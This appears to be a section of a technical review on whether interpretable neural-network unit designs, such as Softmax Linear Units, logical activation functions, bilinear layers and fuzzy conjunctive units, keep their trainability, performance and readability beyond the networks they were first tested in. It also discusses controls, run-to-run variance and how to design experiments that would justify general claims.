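| Whatever is chased runs away | Variables, or some way to apply the same rule to any pair |

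Oskin's product units can handle the first three statements if earlier layers provide suitable operands, but the units don't supply the variables needed for the fourth.

Anyone who names a unit "red square" should test it on scenes with a red circle and a blue square. For a relation, the equivalent test swaps the participants, changing "the cat chases the dog" to "the dog chases the cat". If the unit's output stays the same after the swap, its name should mention only the features. Accuracy on new combinations of familiar features is evidence about the whole network, but it can't show whether the AND units or some other part did the binding.

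## Testing whether a unit type works beyond its first network

A unit type can carry over to a new network in three ways: the network trains, it does its task about as well as a network of ordinary units, and a person can still interpret the units. Success in one is weak evidence of success in the others. Oskin's first language model trained without trouble and nearly matched the GELU baseline on perplexity, but fewer than ten of its units passed the strict test for combining two operands.

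### What each kind of carry-over requires

Testing whether a unit trains reliably requires repeated runs. At the usual 95% confidence level, one successful run is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%, and eight successes out of eight with a rate of up to 31%. Researchers also need to train ordinary units in the same way, because those fail too, as three of Oskin's eight GELU runs did. Eight successes out of eight for the new unit, against five out of eight for the ordinary one, is still weak evidence that the new unit is more reliable. If both types were equally reliable and three of the 16 runs failed, all three failures would fall among the ordinary units about 10% of the time.

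Comparing the task performance of two unit types requires matched parameters, data and training time, and an estimate of how much results vary by chance. Oskin's five converged GELU runs differ only in their starting weights and the order of the data, but their accuracy on LAMBADA ranges from 24.8% to 27.4%. A two-point difference between single runs of two unit types therefore isn't good evidence that one type is better. The comparison should also include simpler versions of the new unit. If a unit both bounds its operands and multiplies them, comparing it only with GELU can't show which change affected performance.

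To measure readability, people must label units without knowing which network the units come from, and the labels must then be tested on new text. An increase in the share of readable units from 35% to 60% is easy to detect with about 60 units of each type, while an increase from 35% to 40% takes about 1,500 of each. The units should come from several training runs, since all the units in one network share any peculiarities of its run.

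Readability comparisons should also use networks that perform equally well, because a worse network can look easier to read. Oskin measured how well a unit's incoming weights predict which tokens drive it. The agreement was 34% to 38% in the converged GELU runs and 41% to 49% in the failed ones. The early layers of the failed networks used fewer than half as many independent directions as those of the converged ones, so they represented less.

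### Softmax Linear Units

The best-designed readability test of any unit here dates from 2022 and didn't involve conjunctions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced GELU with a function that makes the units in a layer compete:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Each unit multiplies its weighted sum by its softmax value, computed across the layer. A feature that strongly drives one unit passes through almost unchanged, while a feature spread over many units shrinks. This should make the network more likely to represent each feature with its own unit.

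On its own, the change made units much easier to interpret but hurt performance. The models performed like ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller, and larger models suffered more. Elhage and colleagues fixed this by adding a LayerNorm, which subtracts the layer's average and divides by its standard deviation. For a layer of four units, the two steps give:

| Weighted sums | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
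|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 3.79, 0, 0, 0 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 4, 1, 4, 1 | 1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02 | 1, −1, 1, −1 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.37, 0.37, 0, 0 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |

After SoLU, the largest value in the first row is ten times the largest in the last row, but after LayerNorm it is less than twice as large. A faint pattern spread over several units can therefore still reach the next layer at nearly full strength. Elhage and colleagues worried that this partly explained why performance recovered. The network might be representing features with small activations that a person would ignore, making those features harder to find than before.

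The algebra supports this worry, because the softmax divides every unit's value by the same total and LayerNorm cancels any common factor. A network with x · exp(x) in place of SoLU would therefore compute the same function. The division changes the activations researchers look at but not the next layer's input.

Elhage and colleagues measured readability in randomised, blinded experiments in which people looked at what activated a unit. The share of units for which a person could quickly find a clear hypothesis rose from 35% to 60%, with about the same test loss as ordinary models. This gain was smaller in the largest models, and the drop in performance without LayerNorm was larger in bigger models. Testing only small models would therefore have overestimated the gain in readability and underestimated the drop in performance.

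Blinding prevents raters from favouring the new design, but their hypotheses could still be wrong. The raters also judged the values before LayerNorm, where hidden features are hardest to see.

The approach doesn't seem to have become widely used. The 12 public language models that Oskin examined in 2026 all use GELU, ReLU or SiLU (a smooth function similar to GELU) rather than SoLU. Much of the later research leaves the model unchanged and extracts features afterwards, for example with sparse autoencoders.

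### Logical activation functions

Lowe and colleagues tested their log-odds units on an unusually wide range of tasks, including parity, image classification, transfer learning, abstract reasoning, recognising Bach chorales and recognising unfamiliar combinations of familiar concepts.

Lowe and colleagues also chose their controls well. They compared their OR unit with ReLU and with MaxOut, an existing two-input unit that outputs max(x, y). OR and MaxOut give the same output unless both inputs are positive. For inputs of 2 and −1, both give 2, but for inputs of 2 and 1, OR gives 3 and MaxOut gives 2. Any advantage over MaxOut must therefore come from adding the inputs when both are positive, not merely from giving each unit two inputs.

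The XNOR unit's success depended on the network. It solved four-input parity perfectly in a tiny network where ReLU reached 60%, and it did well in other shallow networks. But it failed as the only nonlinearity in ResNet50, an image classifier with 50 layers.

Some units shrink their signals, which is a problem in deep networks. If x and y are independent standard normal variables, the XNOR output has a standard deviation of about 0.60. Without rescaling, ten such layers would reduce a signal to less than 1% of its original size. Lowe and colleagues built normalised versions of their units to make training more stable. Shrinkage probably doesn't explain the ResNet50 failure by itself, though, because that network already normalises its signals between layers.

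There is much less evidence about how readable the units are, apart from the sparse weights of the XNOR network on parity. Lowe and colleagues chose the other tasks to survey performance and to see whether logical units help where logical reasoning seems useful, and neither purpose requires identifying what a unit detects.

Lowe and colleagues reported only OR units, so we also can't tell from their results whether AND units are easier to read. AND and OR units should perform equally well, but a person may find it easier to name "plural verb" than "not a verb, or not plural".

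### Bilinear layers

In a bilinear layer, the table of input pairs for an output direction follows from algebra, so it is exact for a layer of any width, trained on any data. However, the table may be simple enough to understand in one network and too complicated in another.

Pearce and colleagues simplify the table by finding its eigenvectors. These are directions at right angles to one another, chosen so that the output is a weighted sum of squares, one for each direction. If only a few weights are large, a person can ignore the rest. This worked in toy tasks, image classifiers and small language models.

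A conjunction looks odd in this form. The product of two inputs is

h₁h₂ = ¼(h₁ + h₂)² − ¼(h₁ − h₂)²

With only one input present, each square is ¼ and the two cancel. With both present, the first is 1 and the second is 0. An AND therefore appears as two directions with equal and opposite weights. Someone who looked only at the first direction would conclude that either input alone is enough.

Depth is a bigger obstacle. One bilinear layer multiplies inputs in pairs, and feeding its output into another gives products of four inputs. With 768 inputs, the table for one output direction has about 295,000 distinct pairs for one layer, but about 14.6 billion distinct products for two. Attention and normalisation between the layers add further complications. Each layer can be read in terms of its own inputs and outputs at any depth, but this doesn't make the whole network readable.

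Pearce and colleagues also found that bilinear layers perform competitively with ordinary ones, so their performance seems to carry over reasonably well. It's unclear how bilinear layers compare with fuzzy units in a language model, because Oskin compared the two only on parity.

### Fuzzy units in attention layers

No other group seems to have published a replication of Oskin's fuzzy units. Oskin's language models have at most about 125 million parameters, and they all train on the same kind of web text. *Through the Looking Glass* includes models with up to seven billion parameters, but other groups trained those models and none contains a fuzzy unit. The evidence that fuzzy units work beyond their first network therefore comes from changes Oskin made to small models trained on one kind of data.

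The largest of these changes was moving the fuzzy pairs from feed-forward layers to attention. In *Legible-by-Construction*, Oskin kept the feed-forward layers ordinary and used fuzzy pairs for the values that some or all attention heads pass on. With only a crispness penalty, the results were:

| Share of heads with fuzzy pairs | Selective channels | LAMBADA accuracy | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
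| None (GELU baseline) | – | 25.4% | 80.7% |
| 50% | 44% | 25.4% | 79.7% |
| 75% | 48% | 23.7% | 80.2% |
| 100% | 56% | 23.7% | 80.4% |

A channel here is one of the products a head passes on. A product can be selective even when only one of its operands varies, so these counts don't show how many channels compute conjunctions.

Each row is a single run. Oskin trained three models in which every head used fuzzy pairs, with different penalties. They scored 23.7%, 23.7% and 24.7% on LAMBADA, all slightly below the range of the five later GELU runs that converged, so using fuzzy pairs in every head probably lowers the score a little. Oskin also reported a "genuine" gain for a model with half fuzzy heads and only a sparsity penalty, but its score of 27.3% is within the GELU range and could easily be chance.

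An earlier pilot had suggested a clearer advantage, with the best results in four-layer models coming from making every head fuzzy. The advantage disappeared with 12 layers. Going from four to 12 layers is a small change compared with the difference between these models and current ones.

The readable units were also in different layers. In Oskin's first model, the few clear conjunctions were almost all in the first feed-forward layer. In attention, the selective channels were mostly in the deeper layers, where they made up 70% to 95% of the total, so a researcher who had studied only the feed-forward model would have looked for readable units in the wrong layers. Oskin judged that about half of the selective channels had a clear meaning. One in layer 6 responded to "everyone", "users" and "politicians", while another responded to "regardless", "going", "the" and "not".

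The attention and feed-forward layers also affect each other. When Oskin combined fuzzy attention with fuzzy feed-forward units, many of the shallow attention channels became constant. Testing a unit type in one component at a time can miss this interaction.

### Fuzzy units against plain sigmoids

*Through the Looking Glass* has the best controls of Oskin's papers. Besides models with GELU and fuzzy pairs, Oskin trained models whose feed-forward units apply a sigmoid or a softplus to a single weighted sum. Softplus, log(1 + eᶻ), always increases, like a sigmoid, but has no upper limit.

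To measure readability, Oskin ranked 512 candidate tokens for each unit in two ways. One ranking used only the unit's incoming weights and the layer's typical state for each token. The other used the unit's measured average output. The overlap between the top of the two lists is 100% if they match and 0% if they match no better than chance:

| Unit | Runs that converged | Perplexity of those runs | Overlap, top 8 tokens | Overlap, top 256 tokens |
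|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 5 of 8 | 19.00–19.65 | 59% | −10% |
| Sigmoid | 5 of 8 | 19.30–19.40 | 78% | 82% |
| Softplus | 8 of 8 | 19.28–19.78 | 80% | 82% |
| Fuzzy pair (operand A) | 8 of 8 | 19.23–19.43 | 79% | 83% |

The fuzzy pair did no better than a plain sigmoid. Softplus did equally well without an upper bound, so bounding isn't what matters for this measure either. Oskin's explanation is that all three functions always rise with the weighted sum, while GELU falls as its input rises toward about −0.75, for example from −0.05 at −2 to −0.16 at −1. About 60% of the weighted sums in the GELU model were in the range where GELU falls.

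The top-256 column exaggerates the practical difference. It covers half of the candidate tokens, and a GELU unit's output is close to zero on many of them, so their exact order matters little to someone trying to name the unit. The top-8 column is more relevant, and GELU scores about 20 percentage points lower there. Part of that gap comes from noise, since two separate measurements of the same GELU units agreed only 72% of the time, compared with 79% for sigmoid units.

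Oskin's test also examines one operand at a time, so its score for a fuzzy pair doesn't take into account that the pair's combination rule is known. Even when the weights correctly predict a list of tokens, those tokens may have no common meaning. The result shows that an improvement over GELU isn't enough to attribute the improvement to the AND, but because of these limits, it doesn't show that fuzzy pairs are useless for readability.

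Someone choosing a unit type by readability alone would have picked ReLU, the only design that clearly lost performance. ReLU scored highest on a version of the overlap measure, but its perplexity was about 10% worse than that of the other models, and its units responded to fewer tokens.

Oskin also counted how many components account for 90% of the predicted token's score. The median was 53 for GELU, 34 for sigmoid, 36 for softplus and 36 for fuzzy pairs. Oskin's previous paper reported a much larger difference for one prediction, with about 1,200 contributors in a GELU model and 15 in a fuzzy model. The two papers used different models and methods, but the counting rule clearly matters. If one unit adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 4, the net contribution is 1 but the absolute total is 9. Counting toward the absolute total instead of the net raises the GELU figure from 53 to almost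 24,000.

One of these findings also holds in a model that another group trained. In Oskin's ReLU model, the absolute count was 98 times the net count, compared with 452 times for GELU. OPT, the only ReLU model among the 12 public ones, had a ratio of 106, while the others ranged from 264 to 1,102. This is a good example of checking a result outside its first network, although it concerns ReLU and rests on one outside model.

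### Whether easier editing carries over

Fuzzy pairs did have an advantage over plain sigmoids when Oskin edited what an existing unit writes. Oskin had already found, in a single model, that such edits rarely affect tokens on which the unit is inactive. The newer paper repeated the test on three fuzzy, three sigmoid and two GELU runs. It also tried a different edit, in which a chosen unit should promote one word whenever another word is the current token:

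| Test | GELU | Sigmoid | Fuzzy pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted change elsewhere when promoting a word (KL divergence) | 0.023 and 0.085 | 0.006–0.041 | 0.003–0.005 |
| New association works and stays local, no repairs | 25% | 1% | 0% |
| New association works and stays local, best repairs | 75% | 33% | 33% |

The first row compares edits of equal strength and supports the earlier finding across several runs. The other two rows show that the advantage doesn't extend to a different kind of edit. A sigmoid outputs 0.5 when its input is 0, so a product of two such sigmoids outputs 0.25, and a newly installed association leaks into unrelated text. GELU outputs 0 when its input is 0, so it is better suited to adding new associations.

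Oskin made two repairs, giving the unit a threshold and using other units in the layer to subtract the constant leak. GELU did best with the threshold alone, while the sigmoid and fuzzy units needed both repairs. Fuzzy units are therefore easier to edit for one operation but not for another, even within the same models.

### What would justify a general claim

Joshi and colleagues argue that claims about what happens inside a trained model should first specify an estimand, the exact quantity that would answer the question. The same approach works for comparing network designs. For the claim that conjunctive units make neural networks easier to understand, a reasonable estimand is the difference in the share of units that people can label correctly between conjunctive and ordinary networks with equal task performance.

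To measure the effect of conjunctions, a researcher should change only how units combine their operands. Oskin's fully fuzzy model also differs from the GELU baseline in its bounded operands, fuzzy attention, crispness penalty and additional loss term. A difference in their results could come from any of these.

Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for a set of explanations that fit the evidence equally well. Better controls make this class smaller. Before Oskin tested plain sigmoids, the overlap results could have meant that readable weights depend on multiplying two operands. The sigmoid result ruled that out, and the softplus result then showed that readable weights don't require an upper bound either. No similar comparison has yet separated the effect of the additional loss term from that of the fuzzy units.

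Finally, a result may not transfer to new conditions. More runs of the same model make the result more certain only for that model. The readability gain from SoLU shrank in the largest models, and the advantage of fully fuzzy attention disappeared between four and 12 layers. The task matters too, since almost half of Oskin's fuzzy units combined two operands on parity, while very few did in the first language model.

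A reasonable experiment would compare GELU, a plain sigmoid, a product of sigmoids and a fuzzy pair in networks with the same attention and loss. Training each type at two sizes, on two kinds of data and with five seeds would take 80 runs. People would then label randomly chosen units without knowing which type they were, and the researchers would test each label on new text.

Researchers would also have to test whether the operands named in a unit's label affect the output. Joshi and colleagues point out that even random structure can score well on automatic labelling tests, so good labels aren't enough. For a unit labelled "A AND B", the test should change A and B separately and together. If the label is right, the unit's effect should depend on both.

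Even 80 successful runs would justify a claim only about similar networks and tasks. Extending it to models a hundred times larger would require either tests at that size or evidence that the result stays stable as size increases. The current evidence is much thinner:

| Design | Trainability | Task performance | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax Linear Units | Trained at several model sizes | About equal to ordinary units, but only with an extra LayerNorm | Blinded ratings rose from 35% to 60%; smaller gain in the largest models |
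| Logical activation functions | XNOR worked in shallow networks but failed alone in ResNet50 | XNOR perfect on a small parity task | Sparse weights on parity; little evidence elsewhere |
| Bilinear layers | Worked in image classifiers and small language models | Competitive with ordinary layers | Exact analysis of each layer; harder across layers |
| Fuzzy pairs, feed-forward | 8 of 8 runs at one size, with an additional loss term | Perplexity within the GELU range | Better than GELU on token lists, but no better than a plain sigmoid |
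| Fuzzy pairs, attention | Single runs of small models; some mixtures with ordinary heads trained | Probably a small loss on LAMBADA when every head is fuzzy | About half of channels selective, and about half of those clear to Oskin |
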